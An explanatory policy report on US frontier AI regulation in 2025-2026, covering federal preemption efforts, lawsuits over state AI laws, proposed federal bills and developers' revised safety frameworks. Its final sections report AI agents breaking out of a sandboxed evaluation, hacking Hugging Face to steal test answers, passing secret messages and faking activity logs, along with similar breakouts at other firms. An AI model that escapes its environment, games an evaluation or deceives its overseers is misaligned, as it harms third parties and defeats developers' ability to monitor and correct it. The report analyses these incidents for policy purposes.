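Under the order, the White House could not ask Congress to preempt state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to requests to Congress, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

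The threat to broadband money was larger on paper, at about $21 billion, or half of a $42.45 billion programme, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Withholding it over AI laws would have raised the constitutional questions of whether the condition was closely enough related to broadband and whether it coerced the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) also told the agency running the programme that it had no power to restrict how states used the money. A broadband consultant, writing in POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, suspected the agency of stalling on the whole $21 billion, which would mean that states without AI laws were waiting too.

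### Lawsuits in Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination when they made or used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, before the act took effect, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it made companies prevent unintended disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.

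On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act, without finding it unconstitutional. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had joined the other side in asking for a pause because legislators might soon replace the law, StateScoop (2026) reported. A Justice Department official wrote that the state had "immediately caved", according to NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law*. A much narrower version became law on 14 May, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026).

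The pause also covers the new law. LawFuel explains that it lasts until 14 days after the court rules on a motion from xAI, and xAI does not have to file that motion until Colorado has finished writing its rules. The state could therefore be unable to enforce either version for a long time, even though no judge has decided who is right.

Minnesota fought a lawsuit over its AI law and has done better so far. In May 2026 it banned AI tools that make fake nude images of real people, with almost unanimous support in both chambers. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the ban took effect. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company and citing Trump's order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The department objected that the ban could cover a generated picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool, which federal law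 would not cover.

The judge refused to block the ban in July and again in September. He found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and counted xAI's late filing against the company, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). He left the First Amendment question open, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) notes, so xAI could still win.

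### Did federal pressure change state laws?

The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the order with narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but gives no evidence, and most of the dates do not fit. In March 2025, Texas legislators abandoned a broad bill resembling Colorado's, and Utah cut back its 2024 law on disclosing the use of AI. Both changes came before the House proposed its moratorium. Texas legislators passed a narrower bill by June.

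Colorado's case is less clear. Its leaders had doubts about the act long before Trump's order. Governor Jared Polis supported the ten-year moratorium, and in May 2025 he and Weiser signed a letter asking legislators to delay the act, which the legislators did that summer. The National Law Review nevertheless attributes the 2026 rewrite partly to pressure from the Trump administration. That pressure does seem to have affected the timing. Lawmakers took up the replacement within about a week of the Justice Department joining the case, though they also had to act before 30 June, when the old act was due to take effect. Colorado would probably have weakened the law anyway, perhaps later or by less.

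The best example of federal pressure working may be a Utah bill that would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. In February 2026 the White House told a Republican leader in the state Senate that it opposed the bill, which did not become law. The bill might have failed anyway, as many do, but a Republican legislature had more reason than a Democratic one to avoid a conflict with Trump.

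The threat had no visible effect in Illinois, where a frontier AI bill won nearly unanimous support, including from Republicans. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The story also reports that state legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025.

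### Could a frontier disclosure law survive in court?

Neither the Colorado case nor the Minnesota case was about a frontier AI law. A developer challenging a law like SB 53 could make three main arguments.

**Interstate commerce.** A developer trains one model for the whole country. *Kevin Frazier Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025) argued that this makes AI different from the pork in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California's rules do not change the pig itself, said Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, but a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. No company can afford 50 training runs, so the strictest state's rules affect people who cannot vote there. A challenger could add that Illinois regulates audits and internal testing that may take place entirely in California. The challenger could also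 argue that a third set of similar reports brings too little benefit to justify its burden under the *Pike* test.

Frazier's argument works best against a law that controls training or release, as SB 1047 would have. SB 53 and its copies mostly require documents, and a company can write one framework for all three states. These laws treat local and outside developers alike, and their cost looks small next to what pork farmers expected from Proposition 12. States would therefore probably defeat the interstate argument. The Justice Department left it out of its Colorado complaint, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, even though Trump's order lists it first among the grounds for suing.

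Free speech claims are the more serious threat. Courts are fairly lenient when a state makes businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. In October 2025, a federal judge applied that standard to uphold a New York law that requires shops to tell customers when they use personal data to set a price (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The retailers appealed.

A developer would reply that catastrophic risk is highly controversial, and that a company forced to publish an assessment of it has to take a side. The federal appeals court that covers California accepted similar arguments twice in 2024. It blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they handled hate speech and other contested categories of content, and a requirement that online businesses write reports about the risks their services posed to children.

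California's best answer is that SB 53 requires developers to describe their own tests and procedures, and lets them choose what to put in their frameworks. The laws blocked in 2024 were largely about what people could see or post online, while SB 53 is about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Confidential incident reports should be even easier to defend, since many industries have to report accidents to officials. The requirement to publish risk assessments is the part of the law most open to challenge, and a court could strike it down while leaving the rest in place.

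An appeal over another California law, which requires AI companies to publish information about their training data, may give an early indication. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A judge declined to block it, and the case went to the same appeals court. SB 53 is less vulnerable to this objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

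**Conflict with federal law.** No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers, so a challenger has to argue that a state law conflicts with some other federal law. The FTC's proposed statement relies on the general ban on deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory is that customers expect an AI system to pursue the goals they give it, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers the answers towards some other goal, even to comply with a state law.

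If a developer adjusts how its hiring tool scores applicants to avoid liability in Colorado and tells nobody, the FTC could call that deception. If the developer clearly tells its customers about the change, it has deceived no one and can obey both laws. The FTC could still argue that the state law obstructs federal policy by pushing companies towards changes that are hard to explain, but that is a much weaker kind of conflict.

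The theory hardly applies to a frontier disclosure law, because a developer that trains its model to refuse help with a biological weapon can say so in its published framework. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) and EPIC (2026) told the FTC that it has no authority to preempt these state laws. An FCC reporting standard would conflict more directly with SB 53, but the FCC would first have to show that Congress, which created it to regulate communications, had given it power over AI models.

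### Should Congress stop the states anyway?

Congress could settle most of this by passing a statute. Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a broad case for one in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*. He argued that AI products are sold in a national market and improve as more people use them, so rules that differ by state hold back everyone. He also argued that small companies can't afford the paperwork that large ones can, and that delay would help China in what some call an AI cold war. State officials, he added, lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence needed to judge frontier models.

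Thierer also objected that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". Supporters of state laws often call the states laboratories that can try different policies. Thierer replied that this does not work if companies everywhere follow the strictest large state, because states that prefer lighter rules never get to test them.

Some Democrats shared part of this worry. Thierer quoted New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, as saying in September 2025 that having different rules in each state was not a good way to inspire innovation. Three months later, she addressed the problem by having New York's act rewritten to match California's.

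The complaint about small firms is weak against the three frontier laws, because their heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue and most start-ups already can't train a frontier model. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws is also weaker than it was in 2025, though Illinois's audit and New York's power to write new rules could strengthen it again. The complaint about large states is harder to answer. Texans did not elect the legislators who decided what a developer must publish about a model that Texans use, but they can read the published information for free, and the publishing requirement doesn't take any product away from them.

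Thierer's point about expertise also has some merit, since an emergency management office may not know what to do with a report about a deceptive model. He wanted the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to oversee frontier safety instead. This concern about expertise would be a good reason to replace the state laws once the centre had the necessary powers and staff, but it is a poor reason to suspend them before then.

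State attorneys general mostly reply as Jeff Jackson of North Carolina did, in a remark quoted by PYMNTS: "Congress hasn't put basic protections in place, and we can't wait." Many of them also want federal rules, and in September 2026 a bipartisan group of 26 asked Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026).

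Supporters of preemption point out that states would keep their general laws, which has some value. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes how eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 under state laws on unfair and deceptive practices, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. But such suits usually come after people have been hurt, so they are a bad way to deal with a risk of mass casualties. They also would not give officials the early reports that SB 53 requires.

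A moratorium would also make a federal law less likely by removing the threat of stricter state rules, which led businesses to accept new national duties in 2003.

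## 2026: federal AI proposals that borrow from the states

The moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have stopped state AI laws without putting federal rules in their place. In 2026, members of Congress drafted bills containing federal rules, many of which came from California, New York and Illinois. The first three proposals in the table would also have overridden state law. The three leading bills in early December leave stricter state laws in force, but Congress has passed none of them.

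| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties and powers | Effect on state law | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (4 June) | Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), with two more House members from each party | Published frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Bars laws that specifically regulate AI model development, for three years | Discussion draft; its frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act |
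| FRONTIER Act (23 July) | The same six | The same, plus emergency orders to suspend models | Bars state duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, with no end date | Referred to committee |
| Senate draft (reported 14 September) | Senate negotiators | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws | No longer among the leading bills |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (19 November) | Trahan | Independent evaluation; power to block dangerous models; no binding safety standards | Leaves stronger state laws | No vote |
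| SAFE AI Act (outline 19 November, text 2 December) | Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability | Leaves stronger state laws | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act (3 December) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Federal approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws | Just introduced |

### The June draft

The Great American AI Act was 269 pages long and also covered topics such as AI-related layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its rules for frontier developers closely followed the state laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows. The draft used the same threshold of 10^26 operations and required the same kinds of framework and transparency report. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety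 incident, as in California, but the reports would have gone to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department.

The draft's main addition was a system of licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations. A large frontier developer would have had to hire one within a year of the act becoming law, and every six months after that. Illinois requires yearly audits and does not require auditors to be licensed. Auditors under the federal draft would also have judged whether a company's precautions were adequate, not just whether it followed its own framework.

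The proposal would have barred states for three years from keeping or enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model. General laws and laws on how companies offer or use AI after release would have survived. The proposal was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but the Future of Privacy Forum expected it to affect the three frontier laws most. Its effect on other laws was harder to predict. A rule on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived, but a rule that forced a company to train its chatbot differently might not have.

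### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later the same six members introduced a narrower bill containing only the frontier rules. It sorts developers into three tiers, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

- Every company that trains a model above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer must also publish and follow a framework, register with the government and hire an independent auditor every year. This tier starts at more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years.
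- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, must also give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to its records.

The FRONTIER Act's spending test covers companies that the state laws do not. A start-up that earned $100 million over three years while spending $2 billion on AI would need a framework and an annual audit under the Act. None of the state laws would require it to have a framework, because its annual revenue is far below $500 million.

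The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover but lets a company promise very little about each. A federal minimum could fix that if the Under Secretary made it demanding enough.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), verification organisations would accept a developer's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is a looser test than their name suggests. A developer could therefore defend a fairly dangerous model by predicting large medical or economic benefits. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the organisation that approved the precautions, but only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The Under Secretary could also revoke the organisation's licence, which may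 give it a stronger reason to be careful.

The FRONTIER Act's incident reporting would improve on the state laws. No state requires a report when a model copies itself to a rented server without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, as in the earlier example. The Act would require one, because it counts loss of control and the theft or escape of model weights as incidents even when nobody is hurt. The June draft had also dropped the injury requirement, but it left out deception by a model, which the July bill put back.

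Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. A company that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation. The June draft had similar penalties, and the Future of Privacy Forum noted that state law could sometimes be harsher than that draft because state law does not clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

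The bill departs most from the state laws by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

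### What the July bill would have left to the states

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports, or disclosures about catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. A state might argue that a duty already in force is not "new", but the clause also bars enforcement, and a court would probably apply it to the three laws in the summary.

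States could still have protected children, regulated businesses that use AI, and set terms for their own purchases of it. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules and opted in to receive federal reports, which the 2015 breach bill had not offered them. California's and Illinois's protections against retaliation would probably also have survived, because they govern how companies treat their staff and do not require disclosures, audits or reports.

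Oddly, the clause might also have left room for a law as strict as SB 1047, because a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models is neither a disclosure rule nor an audit rule. The June draft would have blocked such a ban for three years, since the ban regulates development. Under the July bill, a developer would have had to argue implied preemption, on the grounds that the ban obstructed the federal scheme. The developer might have won by pointing out that the bill protects state rules on AI use only if they impose no duties on developers over training or release.

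The clause would also have removed some protections without replacing them. Suppose a software company earns $600 million a year, has trained one frontier model and has spent $800 million on AI over three years. Illinois will require it to publish a framework and hire an auditor from 2028. The company would have fallen below the FRONTIER Act's large tier, so federal law would have required neither, and the clause would have stopped Illinois from requiring them.

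Some critics of the June draft preferred the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on auditing AI developers, welcomed its narrower preemption and stronger audits in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The sponsors presented preemption as a benefit in itself. Trahan said the bill would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

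The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Stronger duties, still with preemption

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). SB 1047 had included a duty of care, but none of the three state laws has one. Much like the 2022 privacy bill, the Senate draft offered a stricter federal law in exchange for preempting state AI laws.

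It was competing with several other AI proposals. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. John Kennedy was about to introduce a "kill switch" bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of these bills to move soon.

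On 16 September a coalition wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. The coalition urged Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group. Consumer groups had made the same objection to the breach bills of 2015.

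By contrast, Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would have overridden some state laws, though it borrowed language from SB 53, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The government could have blocked a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have had 72 hours after completing an assessment to report such a risk. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft set out policies the company had been advocating since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

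### Three bills that leave stricter state laws alone

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the outline of the SAFE AI Act appeared on 19 November. Jacobs called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy represents Utah, where the White House opposed a frontier AI bill in February. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act two weeks after the other two proposals, in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

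*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both rely on independent organisations to evaluate models. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties.

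The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest on AI that helps build its successors. CAISI could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in the research. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. But apart from emergency orders, most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. State laws would matter a good deal in the meantime, and if a federal ceiling took effect immediately, there could be a long gap with no equivalent duties.

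A federal floor would not end duplicate paperwork. A developer would answer to the Commerce Department as well as three states, and any state could add its own requirements. Like the federal minimum wage, though, the federal rules would apply in the other 47 states even if those states passed none of their own.

### What changed between June and December

A series of incidents made AI safety more urgent to legislators. In July an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and accessed systems it was not supposed to reach. House members responded with a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a breakout that same week when she helped introduce the FRONTIER Act. The incident probably had little effect on the Act's contents, since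 its text is dated 22 July and its sponsors had been developing it from the June draft. The September coalition letter and the SAFE AI sponsors also cited incidents, so there is better evidence that incidents influenced the later proposals.

In a July statement, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, also asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. Rep. Whitesides's office describes a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to the statement. The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth address the same concern, but that alone does not show that the statement inspired them.

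Public opinion is harder to connect to the bills. A poll that Transformer published in early December found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. The result may have encouraged legislators, but a single poll cannot show whether opinion had changed since June.

Preemption most likely disappeared because Democrats no longer needed to offer it to get a bill through a Republican House. The three bills without it all appeared after the elections of 3 November, which gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. The July incident doesn't explain the change, because the Senate draft and Anthropic's proposal came after it and still included preemption. Republicans made a similar change on privacy, dropping private lawsuits from their bill after winning both chambers.

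The main evidence for that explanation is the timing, which is only suggestive. Maloy's support for a floor shows that at least one Republican did not insist on preemption. But Trahan's revised bill lost Obernolte as a formal sponsor, though she says they are still talking. Cantwell, who wrote the 2024 privacy draft with a Republican, set out six principles for frontier AI law in October, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). As the committee's senior Democrat, she is in line to lead it in January.

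### The White House's own arrangements

While Congress debated, the White House began overseeing frontier developers without a new statute. In early June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for certain developers to share models with the government before release, so that agencies could assess national security and cybersecurity risks. His December 2025 order, by contrast, targeted state AI laws but set no safety rules.

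The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The accord is not a statute, and Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that would penalise developers for missing the deadline.

Developers may still find the arrangements hard to refuse. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that developers already treat federal approval almost as a condition of release. A company that depends on government contracts or goodwill has good reason to cooperate, whether or not the law requires it to. But the White House can relax these arrangements without a vote in Congress.

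The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have limited this informal power by making the bill's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the White House had told a company to hold back a model on those grounds without using the bill's procedure, the company could have ignored the instruction or challenged it in court.

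The binding rules are so far the states' own, and New York's law takes effect the day after the auditor deadline.

### Could a federal standard replace state duties?

No current federal arrangement appears to qualify under the state laws' federal equivalence clauses. California and New York accept a federal substitute only for incident reports, and neither sharing a model before release nor hiring an auditor is a way to report later incidents. The Illinois clause covers the whole act, but it requires much more than a deadline for hiring auditors.

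The June and July bills would have made these clauses largely irrelevant by overriding the state duties themselves, but the clauses become useful under a federal floor. If a revised FRONTIER Act kept July's broad definition of an incident and set a deadline of 72 hours or less, California and New York could probably both accept federal reports. Illinois might accept the July bill's combination of annual audits and continuing assessments, as long as the audits also covered incident reporting. It would be less likely to accept tests by the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators, because it requires independent audits.

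State law could also give the voluntary federal arrangements some legal force, because SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises in its framework to give federal agencies a model before release, or to hire an outside auditor by a certain date, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for breaking that promise.

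## 2026: how frontier developers have responded to the state laws

Large AI developers published safety policies before any state required them to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares voluntary policies from twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish such a policy and allowed the state to fine them for not following it. Brookings estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. In the law's first year, these companies published fuller policies but withdrew some of their firmest promises. A state official also concluded that the year's best-known AI incident fell outside the reporting rules.

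### Separate documents for the law

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan*, 2025). OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, almost five months after the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached (*AI Safety Index*, 2026). Microsoft revised its framework in February.

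Anthropic and OpenAI both kept their older voluntary policies alongside the new documents. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, describes what the company thinks best practice should be. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices that go beyond the law.

This separation limits what California can enforce. The state can penalise a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, and both companies have named the newer document as that framework. The state therefore probably cannot penalise them in the same way for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, though the act also bans misleading statements about compliance (Fortune, 2026).

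OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the required topics but commits the company to little. It sorts models into three tiers of danger for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the top cyber tier can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it decides whether a model has reached a danger threshold partly by "holistic judgment". Most of the loss-of-control tiers are exploratory, and OpenAI says only that it "may" consult outside experts.

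### What companies added and dropped

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. The table gives its counts for five revisions published after SB 53 took effect. The Anthropic row is for the company's voluntary policy. The last count includes a few commitments that companies moved to other documents.

| Revised policy | Added | Strengthened | Weakened or removed | Example |
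|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | 26 | 4 | 56 | Dropped a promise to pause training until security was adequate |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | 11 | 10 | 6 | Clearly announced none of the six weakenings |
| Meta, version 2 | 57 | 13 | 11 | "Do not release" a high-risk model became "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 8 | 4 | 9 | Reviews its framework every 12 months instead of every six |
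| xAI, June 2026 | 10 | 10 | 24 | Replaced a numerical limit on dishonesty with a general test of acceptable risk |

The counts give large and small changes equal weight. Meta's new rule still requires strong evidence that safeguards have reduced a high-risk model's danger to a moderate level. Anthropic made a larger change: it had promised to pause training if a model became too capable for its security measures, but now promises to delay development only in some circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead.

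The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some cited competitors. Competition is therefore a more likely reason for these changes than SB 53, which never required such pledges. But the law did not stop companies from withdrawing them.

Microsoft's change may be a direct effect of regulation. The company said it was adjusting its schedule "to align with regulatory obligations", and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a review at least every twelve months. A legal minimum seems to have replaced a stricter voluntary practice, whereas the California effect described in the first section assumes that a company already doing more than the law requires will continue to do so.

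Anthropic had predicted that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. It announced the end of its pause pledge, but Zhu found that it never mentioned dropping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Across eight revisions by six companies, readers could not clearly identify 64% of the significant changes from the company's own explanation. For 30%, the explanation did not mention even the general type of commitment affected.

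Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% of those in the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but there is no sign that it helped. AI models did much of the coding, and no second person checked it independently, so the percentages are approximate. Zhu got similar overall results when he had two other AI models recode a sample.

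SB 53 requires a company to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework, but not a list of what it changed. xAI published no explanation for its June revision. Unless xAI uses another document as its California framework, the omission may have broken the law. Anthropic's compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the list against them. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

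### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring, at that risk level, special safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

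OpenAI rejected that reading of its framework. Fortune reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. There is no public sign that California has fined anyone under SB 53 yet.

The dispute was over the meaning of words OpenAI had chosen itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Clearer promises would be easier to enforce, but SB 53 gives companies little reason to make them. For instance, if OpenAI didn't consult an outside expert, it would be hard to prove that this broke the framework it published in May.

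### Was the Hugging Face hack a critical safety incident?

An incident in July was a harder test of the law's reporting rules. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an isolated environment without internet access. AI agents running on the models used a previously unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the evaluation's answers. KQED reported that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

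Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its models' role five days later. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. About 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) were less certain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt, which rules out three of the four kinds of critical safety incident. The fourth requires three elements, which the table compares with what is now public.

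| Element | Evidence | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Agents left one another secret messages and faked logs | Probably |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour | The test measured hacking ability, not whether models would deceive OpenAI | Probably |
| The deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents attacked a real company without human direction, but caused limited financial harm | Disputed |

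When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Snow also spoke before the METR report came out. The evidence about the logs makes the case for reporting stronger than it looked then, but OpenAI could still reasonably argue that the third element was missing.

That uncertainty is a weakness in the law. Officials need incident reports partly to work out whether a model has become more dangerous, but a developer has to report a model's deception only if the deception has already shown a materially higher risk. Even for a reportable hack, the law would have required only a brief report. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would have made no difference.

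The older breach notification law could have applied more easily. If the agents had taken unencrypted personal data that it covers, Hugging Face would have had to notify the affected Californians, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would not have had to notify Hugging Face's customers, because it did not own the data.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. SB 53 could still be relevant even if the incident was not reportable, because OpenAI had published its governance framework shortly before. The framework describes isolating models and restricting their outside connections by default, so Bonta could ask whether OpenAI followed its own procedures, although a safeguard can fail even when a company does what it said it would.

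Bonta could also look into what the August investigation left out. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May but limited the researchers to an 18-day period in June and July. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

### Other incidents, and reports nobody can see

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May, Mission Local reported. SB 53 covered none of these incidents, according to the same article. The public accounts describe unauthorised access, but not injuries or the kind of deception OpenAI's agents used in July, so the case for reporting them is weaker than it was for the Hugging Face hack.

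By November the California governor's office was citing dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms. An escape that hurt nobody would raise the same questions about deception and catastrophic risk as the Hugging Face hack. In the German case, about four months passed before the public learned from journalists what had happened.

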